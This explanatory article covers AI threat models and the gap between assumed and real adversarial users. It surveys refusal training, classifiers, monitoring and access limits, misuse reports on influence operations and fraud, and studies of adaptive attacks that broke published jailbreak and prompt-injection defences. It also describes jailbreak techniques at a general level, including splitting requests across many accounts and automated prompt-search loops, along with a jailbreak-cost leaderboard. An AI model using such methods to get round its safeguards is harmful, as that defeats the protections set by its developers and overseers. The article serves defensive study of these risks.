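# When adversarial users invalidate the threat models that AI developers assumed

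## What is a threat model, and what do AI developers assume about users?

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who may attack a system, what they want, what they can do, and which attacks the designers leave out. Software engineers used threat models long before chatbots existed. AI developers have adopted the method because no product can withstand every possible attacker, so they have to decide in advance which attackers to defend against.

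Many of the most likely attackers of a public AI system are its customers. An adversarial user is a person or group with ordinary or purchased access who deliberately seeks behaviour the developer meant to prevent, such as getting instructions for a weapon or working malicious code. These users don't need to break into anything, because they can attack by typing into the product's text box. The developer's assumptions about them determine which requests it blocks, how thoroughly it tests those blocks and how long it expects the protection to last.

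### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should be secure, plus the exact guarantee it gives under those conditions. It sorts assumptions about the adversary into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without limits on the attacker, either nobody can falsify a claim that a system is safe or anybody can, because an attacker with no limits always wins. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that an attack success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from tests with different kinds of attacker cannot be compared.

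Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, 2026 guidance for engineering teams, starts with what needs protecting. Its list goes beyond databases and passwords to include users' safety, their trust in the output and the integrity of the instructions that the system follows. It then covers who the adversaries are, what they are trying to achieve and how the system could help them, intentionally or not.

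Suppose a company runs a general chat assistant on its own servers and offers it to anyone with an email address. It wants to protect its users' private conversations, the people whom bad output could hurt, and the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model elsewhere). The adversary's goal might be a recipe for a dangerous substance, a batch of fraudulent letters or just an embarrassing screenshot. The company might plan for adversaries whose skill comes from reading forums about tricking chatbots rather than doing their own research, and whose resources are a few evenings and the price of a subscription. Their access is limited to typing, uploading files and reading replies. The company treats a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the data centre, a bribed employee, and any fact as easily found in a library book as out of scope.

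Researchers grade attackers' access and knowledge on a common scale. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives four levels, from white-box (complete access to the model and an understanding of its defences) through grey-box and black-box to no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). The assistant's users are roughly black-box attackers, since they can send queries but cannot see inside the model. The company would still be unwise to rely on their not knowing how its defences work. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and should keep secret only what they can easily replace and repeated queries cannot reveal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise warns against threat models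 that place unrealistic constraints on the attacker.

Real threat models have the same parts, with more careful exclusions. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from the US developer Anthropic, describes the threat model behind the release of its model Claude Opus 4. It concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic stated in the accompanying announcement that the new measures did not aim to stop misuse unrelated to such weapons, or the extraction of single, commonly available facts. To avoid encouraging attempts, the company withheld the specific weapons pathways it had prioritised, so outsiders cannot check that part.

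Anthropic's threat model for theft of the weights covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state programmes that single out the company. Anthropic excludes these programmes because it expects the model to add little to the harm such states can already do, but that expectation could prove wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusions by amending a footnote to put all sophisticated insiders out of scope. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

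### Why AI strains the method

A programmer can make a website's date field reject anything that isn't a date. A chat assistant, however, accepts any text in any language, and often images and audio, so nobody can list all the inputs to test. Microsoft explains that conventional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream, so a sentence buried in a document may work as a command. In a separate account of its development rules for AI, Microsoft includes prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates and stored memory among the entry points for unsafe input.

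The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again. According to Microsoft, a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Microsoft therefore advises teams to rank threats by impact rather than by impact multiplied by likelihood, which makes severe but rare failures look negligible.

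An adversary can improve the odds of success by trying again. If a forbidden request gets through on 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95 per cent at 300 attempts. Random testing is a poor guide to rarer faults, which a determined attacker does not search for at random. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in a billion.

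The same assistant may also help with homework, tax returns and network administration, and Microsoft observes that combining data, tools and agents on one platform makes it much harder to enforce limits on what they are used for. Computer security is a difficult case because a criminal and a paid professional may make identical requests for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic wrote in its 2026 description of the safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5, that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

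*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, describes three roles that the same language model can fill in a threat model: an asset worth stealing, a control that guards other assets, and a threat actor, since hostile text can turn the model against the system around it.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers respond by combining safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit misuse. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that members of this industry body use or study, and their known limitations.

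**Refusal training** changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. A developer who relies on it assumes that dangerous requests can be recognised and that the user runs the model as the developer trained it. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, defeats the first assumption. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful ones. Anthropic worries most about "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which draw out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. The experts it consulted believed that AI would add to weapons risk mainly by helping with long processes that require repeated interaction, so a jailbreak that yields a single answer is of little use to the attacker.

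**Safety classifiers** are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. To build Claude Opus 4's classifiers, Anthropic specified which uses were prohibited, which were permissible but close to the threat, and which were plainly harmless. It then generated synthetic examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Developers can add a safety margin by having a classifier deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This approach assumes that the danger is visible in the text being checked. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately has little basis for blocking a request that is harmless by itself but is one of fifty that are dangerous together.

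With **account monitoring**, the developer searches records of past use for signs of misuse, and can then restrict the account or improve the classifiers. These checks can use more time and computing power than checks made during a conversation, but they come too late to stop the answer being reviewed, and privacy and data-retention rules limit them. They help most when one person's activity stays under one account and losing that account would matter to that person.

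**Access limits** reserve riskier capabilities for customers the developer has vetted. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic checked an organisation's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. These limits work only if the developer knows who a customer is, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

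Engineers call the combination defence in depth: each layer should catch some of what the others miss. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through. That independence is doubtful. A project split into innocent-looking pieces can get past both refusal training and classifiers for the same reason, and a thief who runs stolen weights on other machines escapes the classifiers, monitoring and access limits together. Developers also can't add layers without limit because, as Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges, controls add development effort, slow the system down and need people to review what they flag.

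Developers test the stack by red-teaming, which means attacking the system themselves or authorizing others to attack it. Anthropic's standard for Claude Opus 4 required evidence that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm compared with other available tools. The standard did not specify the hours of testing, the testers' level of access or the pass mark. A good red-teaming result therefore depends on the threat model's assumptions, because the developer decides what counts as realistic.

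### Six assumptions about users

The layers depend on a few shared beliefs about users. Developers write some of these down and leave others implicit in the design.

| Assumption | What depends on it | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows which harms users will seek | The topics that refusal training and classifiers cover | Serious or common misuse in an area that the developer did not prepare for |
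| Few users will spend the effort that a successful attack takes | Confidence in classifiers and in red-teaming results | Attackers who spend far more than expected, or cheap methods that spread to people who spend nothing |
| Misuse shows within one conversation | Refusal training and classifiers | Harmful projects whose separate requests all look harmless |
| Accounts reveal who is behind them | Account monitoring and access limits | One attacker behind many accounts, or a false identity that passes vetting |
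| Users cannot alter the model | Refusal training above all | Users who retrain the model until it stops refusing |
| Users cannot tamper with the machine | Every safeguard that runs as software | Interference with chips or memory that changes or exposes what the software protects |

The assumption about effort matters more than it may seem. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so it claims that successful ones take a great deal of effort to produce. Outsiders have begun to measure this. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A higher price protects a model only if it exceeds what attackers will pay. Similarly, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*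 describes a defence that lengthens an attack from one second to ten, and does not count this as a gain in robustness.

Whether users can alter a model depends first on how the developer releases it. Users of a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, have no direct access to the weights. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its red-teaming standard might be impossible to meet for released weights, because further training would likely remove the safeguards easily. Users can still alter a hosted model if it keeps learning from them, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

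Discussions of AI threat models have mostly left out tampering with the machine. Carlini and colleagues mention attackers who flip individual bits in a model's weights, but place such attacks outside the scope of the defences they discuss. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) treat hardware as one of five places to attack an AI system, along with the model, its data, its software and its run-time environment. They consider ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in academic papers, provided that the attacker has access. That access is much harder to get for someone chatting with a model on a distant server than for someone who owns the device it runs on.

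### False assumptions and failed safeguards

A threat model amounts to a conditional promise that the system keeps property *P* as long as attackers stay within assumptions *A*. If *P* fails while *A* holds, a safeguard has failed, but if an attacker does something that *A* ruled out, the assumption was false, however well the safeguards worked. Carlini and colleagues expect researchers to observe this distinction. They consider an attack that the designers never claimed to resist worth publishing, since it may show that the defence has little practical use, but they say it "is not a break of the defense".

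Suppose a user asks the chat assistant for malicious code in one conversation and the classifier fails to block the request. The company expected such attempts, so it retrains the classifier. Another user opens forty accounts and uses each to request a fragment of code that any programmer might want. Every classifier may be working as intended, and retraining them to block the fragments would mostly block requests from honest programmers. Before it can choose a remedy, the company has to drop the assumption that misuse is visible within one conversation, and probably the assumption that each account represents one person.

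Wrong assumptions about effort are harder to classify, because they can come from misjudging either the safeguard or the users. If a developer expected a jailbreak to take experts several weeks and somebody finds one in an afternoon, the estimate was wrong because the classifier was weaker than the developer believed. If the jailbreak did take several weeks, but far more people than expected were willing to spend that long, the safeguard was as strong as the developer believed and only the assumption about users was wrong.

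Developers also have an interest in which attacks they declare out of scope, because those attacks do not count against the safeguard. Even the word "jailbreak" is open to dispute, as the SecurityWeek headline *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* indicates. A declared exclusion settles what the developer promised, but whether the developer was right to exclude an attack depends on who tries it and how much harm they can do.

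## Which feared misuses did not appear, and what appeared instead?

A developer can overestimate a threat, expect it at the wrong time, or underestimate or miss it. A developer who overestimated a threat can relax the safeguard against it and stop inconveniencing harmless users, but relaxing the safeguard would be a mistake if the threat is only late. A threat the developer underestimated or missed may need a safeguard that nobody has built yet.

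When developers find little of the misuse they feared, it is hard to tell whether they overestimated the threat or it is just late. Knowing what has stopped attackers helps. The threat was probably overestimated if attackers lack access that the owners of real systems have no reason to grant. But it may still arrive if the tools were too weak or attackers had not learned to use them well.

### OpenAI's early fear of disinformation

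OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text, in stages during 2019. It published a small version in February and held back the largest until November because it feared misuse, including the mass production of misleading text.

The same fear shaped OpenAI's plans for GPT-3, which it opened to outside developers in June 2020 through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a hosted model). According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It first based its usage rules and misuse detection on the risks that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from its programming model, Codex.

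OpenAI then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common, so it gave these threats too little weight. OpenAI did not publish counts for each kind of misuse, so its account shows that other misuse was common but not that political disinformation was rare.

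OpenAI expected disinformation to take the form of long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier influence operations, so it limited the length of the text that GPT-3 would produce. After a pilot study, it concluded that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies, and came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. It also built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, because academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. The company admitted that it had been slower to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

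### Attackers with more access than real systems allow

Academic researchers made a clearer overestimate. Between April and July 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry. It compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six attacks that researchers study most. Two of these attacks usually involve tampering with training data, one alters inputs to make the model err, one copies a model using its outputs, and two infer private facts about the training data.

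Papers on tampering tend to assume that the attacker can alter a large share of the training data. Of 16 papers on poisoning (tampering that makes a model less accurate), 13 assumed a share of 10 to 30 per cent, and the other three assumed more. In the survey, 71.6 per cent of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data.

Researchers also assumed that attackers could make more queries than many respondents allowed. Among the respondents, 36.5 per cent allowed outsiders no queries, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about 16 per cent set no limit. Only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that attacks required in eight of 11 papers on fooling a model with altered inputs without seeing inside it.

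Researchers had exaggerated how much attackers could typically reach, but Grosse and colleagues found that each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems. Attackers may also be able to reach systems indirectly. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 10 per cent took more than three quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant material before anyone collected it. Nearly half of all respondents took models from third parties and trained them further, so an attacker could tamper with one of those models.

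The survey covers industrial systems in 2023, mostly in Europe and North America, and the researchers did not seek out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. A public chat assistant is close to the unlimited end of the survey's range of query limits, so its developer can take little reassurance from the finding. The researchers also warn that a company can easily change its query limits, and that a security assessment should not depend on them.

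Companies must also decide whether attacks are common enough to justify defending against them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most applications have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that are hard to fool. Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and making it robust lowers its accuracy by *z*. If a successful attack costs the company the same as an ordinary error, and training costs nothing extra, robustness is worthwhile only when *z* is smaller than *pA*. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks on 1 per cent of its inputs, the loss of accuracy must be less than 0.95 percentage points.

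If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation allows a loss of about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money beyond the reach of the courts. Their argument applies better to a company that sorts documents than to one whose model might help somebody make a weapon.

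### Influence operations with small audiences

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The people behind these networks had repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities, although AI-run cyber espionage came to light soon afterwards.

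OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Category 1 activity stays on one platform and does not spread, while Category 4 activity reaches the mainstream media. The ratings below come from the 2025 report and three OpenAI reports from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

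| Operation and date of report | Likely origin | Main subject | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, October 2025 | Russia | Praise for Russia's role in Africa and criticism of Ukraine | 2, lowered from 3 |
| Nine—emdash Line, October 2025 | China | The South China Sea, the Philippines and Hong Kong | 2 |
| Trolling Stone, February 2026 | Several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | The arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader | Low end of 4 |
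| No Bell, February 2026 | Russia | Geopolitics in Africa | Low end of 4 |
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | China | US tariffs and technology policy | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | A supposed think tank that rated countries' sovereignty | Lower end of 3 |

Trolling Stone and No Bell got their higher ratings because news sites in Argentina and Africa published their articles. Many of No Bell's articles carried the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. The operations did much worse on social media, where Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. In both cases the articles spread further than the posts, which complicates OpenAI's view in 2022 that short posts might be the greater risk.

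The ratings measure how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. They are also provisional. In 2024, OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. OpenAI lowered the rating after the French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the site administrators' knowledge.

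One reason for the small audiences is that making text cheaper to produce does not attract readers. In an operation that OpenAI calls Fish Food, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The fear in 2019 was largely that AI would make writing cheaper, but these operators seem to have had more trouble finding an audience than producing text.

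OpenAI can also rate only the operations it learns about, usually because somebody used its models. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI concluded from these reports that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran on their own machines. An operation that relied entirely on such models would not appear in OpenAI's records.

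### Persuasion in conversation

Experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere suggest that people who feared AI-driven manipulation misjudged its timing, although these ratings could be taken to mean that they overestimated the threat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade a stranger or, in the control group, an AI chatted about something neutral.

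In the tests of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of the control group. Randomly chosen laypeople shifted opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after doing paid research and with prizes of up to £1,000 on offer. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

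Another experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage appears to come from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Someone trying to mislead people would therefore lose little persuasive power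 by making things up.

Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part in a paid study and talked for a median of 14 minutes, whereas most of the operations in OpenAI's reports posted comments and articles that people could scroll past. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such long conversations are hard to obtain outside a survey, that platforms' identity checks may keep an AI from reaching its targets, and that the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

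The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Even so, operators could come closer to the experimental conditions without a better model, by holding conversations instead of posting comments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations have already begun to use AI this way. A developer who dropped safeguards against political manipulation because of the low ratings would be assuming that few others will do the same.

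### Novices in the laboratory

The fear that AI will help an untrained person make a biological weapon is harder to check, because nobody can wait for cases to accumulate. Anthropic's threat model for Claude Opus 4 is based on a version of this fear.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory side of this fear with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

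The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

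The uncertainty is so wide because hardly any of the novices finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12 per cent without and 27 per cent with. Both predictions were much too high. But they also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside the confidence interval, so it is still unclear whether the forecasters overestimated the AI's contribution.

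Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people from the language-model group reached that point. A pooled analysis, which they designed after the trial, estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for cloning, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

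The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It may also have understated what AI can contribute, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and more skilled users might have got more help from them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also cannot rule out danger from models released after the summer of 2025. For now, the case fits best among threats that may arrive later than people feared, because some of the errors that held the novices back, such as wrong sequences, are ones a better model may not make.

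### Fraud and sexualised images

Fraudsters can make money from only a few hundred people, and AI helps them talk to each one. OpenAI began reporting on scam networks in early 2025, a year after its first report on misuse. The delay suggests that fraud got too little weight at first, though it may also reflect when scammers started using the tools.

One network, which very likely operated from Cambodia, bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in luxury. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff, with help from ChatGPT, then continued the conversation on Telegram and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thinks the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest an income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

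In another scheme, scammers used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers who could recover money that people had already lost to other criminals. The FBI publicly warned about the scheme.

These schemes had an engaged audience, which most of the political operations lacked. The first network paid for its audience and then held long private conversations with people who had chosen to reply. Those conditions are much closer to the ones in the experiments where AI proved so persuasive, which makes it harder to dismiss AI persuasion as an effect that appears only in the laboratory.

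Blocking every request that mentions a scam would be a poor remedy, since many come from people who suspect that someone is trying to cheat them, and the block could hurt the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out, though this is a company's estimate about its own product.

Sexualised imagery is another harm that got too little weight. In early 2026, users made sexualised images with Grok, xAI's chatbot. An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. Developers had some warning. In 2022, OpenAI reported that erotic content correlated with misuse and that existing test sets did not capture it. OpenAI was writing about text, but a company that adds image generation to a chatbot has good reason to expect users to ask for erotic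 images too.

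## Why do safeguards that pass testing fail once the public arrives?

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and it was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft wrote in its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that it had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for the kind that a group of users coordinated within 24 hours of the launch. More testing for the abuses it had anticipated would not have revealed this one. Tay also learned from its users, so people acting together could change what it said to everyone else, and a tester working alone might never have noticed this.

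Microsoft's Bing chatbot had problems in February 2023 without a coordinated attack. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit the intended tone. Microsoft also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for general discovery and social entertainment. People who chat for entertainment have more reason to continue a session than people who want a search result.

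Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. In another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that the vast majority of people found their answers within five exchanges, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. A tester who copied typical use would therefore have spent little time on very long conversations. The cap was a quick fix, but it also cut off harmless long conversations.

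### Rare failures at public scale

Even a team that tests for the right kind of abuse can miss a rare failure, because the public makes far more attempts than the team can. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, as in the earlier calculation for a single persistent attacker.

Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 attempts. A test of 10,000 attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure. Ten million attempts by the public would produce 100 failures on average.

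After *n* independent attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a safeguard withstands 10,000 test attempts without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million public attempts could still produce 3,000 failures. To be 95 per cent confident that those ten million attempts would produce fewer than one failure on average, a developer would need about 30 million test attempts without a failure, three times as many as the public would make.

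Public contests suggest that failures are often much more common than this when people try to cause them. In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI safety company Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge with $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to make 22 language models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, of which 62,000 succeeded. Even a small test would detect that rate, about one in 29, if its attacks were as good. In a later contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models by planting instructions in material that the models read, and Gray Swan reported in March 2026 that every model had failed at least once.

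### Attackers who learn and share

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but an attacker whose request is refused can change it and try again. The attacker may learn from the reply which part caused the refusal, so the tenth attempt can have a much better chance than the first. A tester who runs a fixed list of prompts doesn't adapt to refusals and will underestimate what this attacker can do.

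Attackers also share what works. In the example above, the public would cause about 100 failures in ten million independent attempts. If one of those failures is a universal jailbreak and its finder posts it on a forum, anyone who copies it will probably succeed until the developer blocks it. The number of failures then depends mostly on how many people see the post and how quickly the developer responds.

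The rule of three also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Microsoft could have run a million clean five-question sessions without learning how Bing behaved after the fifteenth question. A developer who tests only in English, or only with text, gets no assurance about other languages or images. The formula is most useful as a warning about how little a clean test proves even when its assumptions hold.

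### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks that somebody chose before seeing how the defence responds. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing models, but a defence can pass one just because its designers have seen those attacks before.

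In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that the model acts against its user.

Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence and ran it in a loop. A program proposed prompts, scored the results and used the promising prompts to produce new ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

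| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task or its rules | 3 | Above 95 per cent for all three |
| Training the model on examples of known attacks | 3 | 96 to 100 per cent |
| Separate filters that inspect inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90 per cent for three, 71 per cent for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 2 | One bypassed in every case; 76 per cent for the other, or 95 per cent when the attacker knew its design |

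In static tests, attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two of the defences that use extra instructions. Against one of the trained models, they succeeded 2 per cent of the time in static tests and 96 per cent of the time in adaptive ones. The static figures were accurate for the attacks tested, but they were a very poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

The designers of the training-based defences collected or generated attacks, trained the model to resist them and relied on it to generalise to new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that it did not generalise well enough, and that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break with a new attack. The same problem applies to much of AI safety testing. For example, a developer who retrains a classifier on last month's jailbreaks and then tests it on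 similar ones could easily make this mistake.

People also did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time, though no single contestant had to beat every scenario. A public product faces attackers in the same way, since each defence has to withstand whichever person is best at breaking it.

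Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. Their results therefore do not show that a member of the public could break every defence with few resources. Against the filters, the search program also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial product would normally hide. They tested the defences mostly one at a time, although they report that combining several filters did not solve the problem. They still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

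### The price of finding a jailbreak

Developers who accept that a sufficiently determined attacker will succeed still need to know how much effort an attack takes. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to measure that effort in dollars for the leaderboard it launched in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), describes a static test that is much larger and more varied than most.

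Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These included 23 basic ways of presenting a harmful request, and additions such as false claims of authority, changes of format and fixed follow-up messages. The techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had assembled by hand.

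The researchers measured success on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were expert-reviewed technical requests, chosen because they would be hard to explain as innocent work. The other half were plainly harmful. Nearly all the technical requests in chemistry and explosives failed without a jailbreak. Experts disagreed most about how harmful the requests in these two areas were.

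Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, because testing every combination on every request would have taken too many resources. Combinations that worked on at least half of the eight went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed that round went on to all 72 in the domain. The researchers counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72.

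| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

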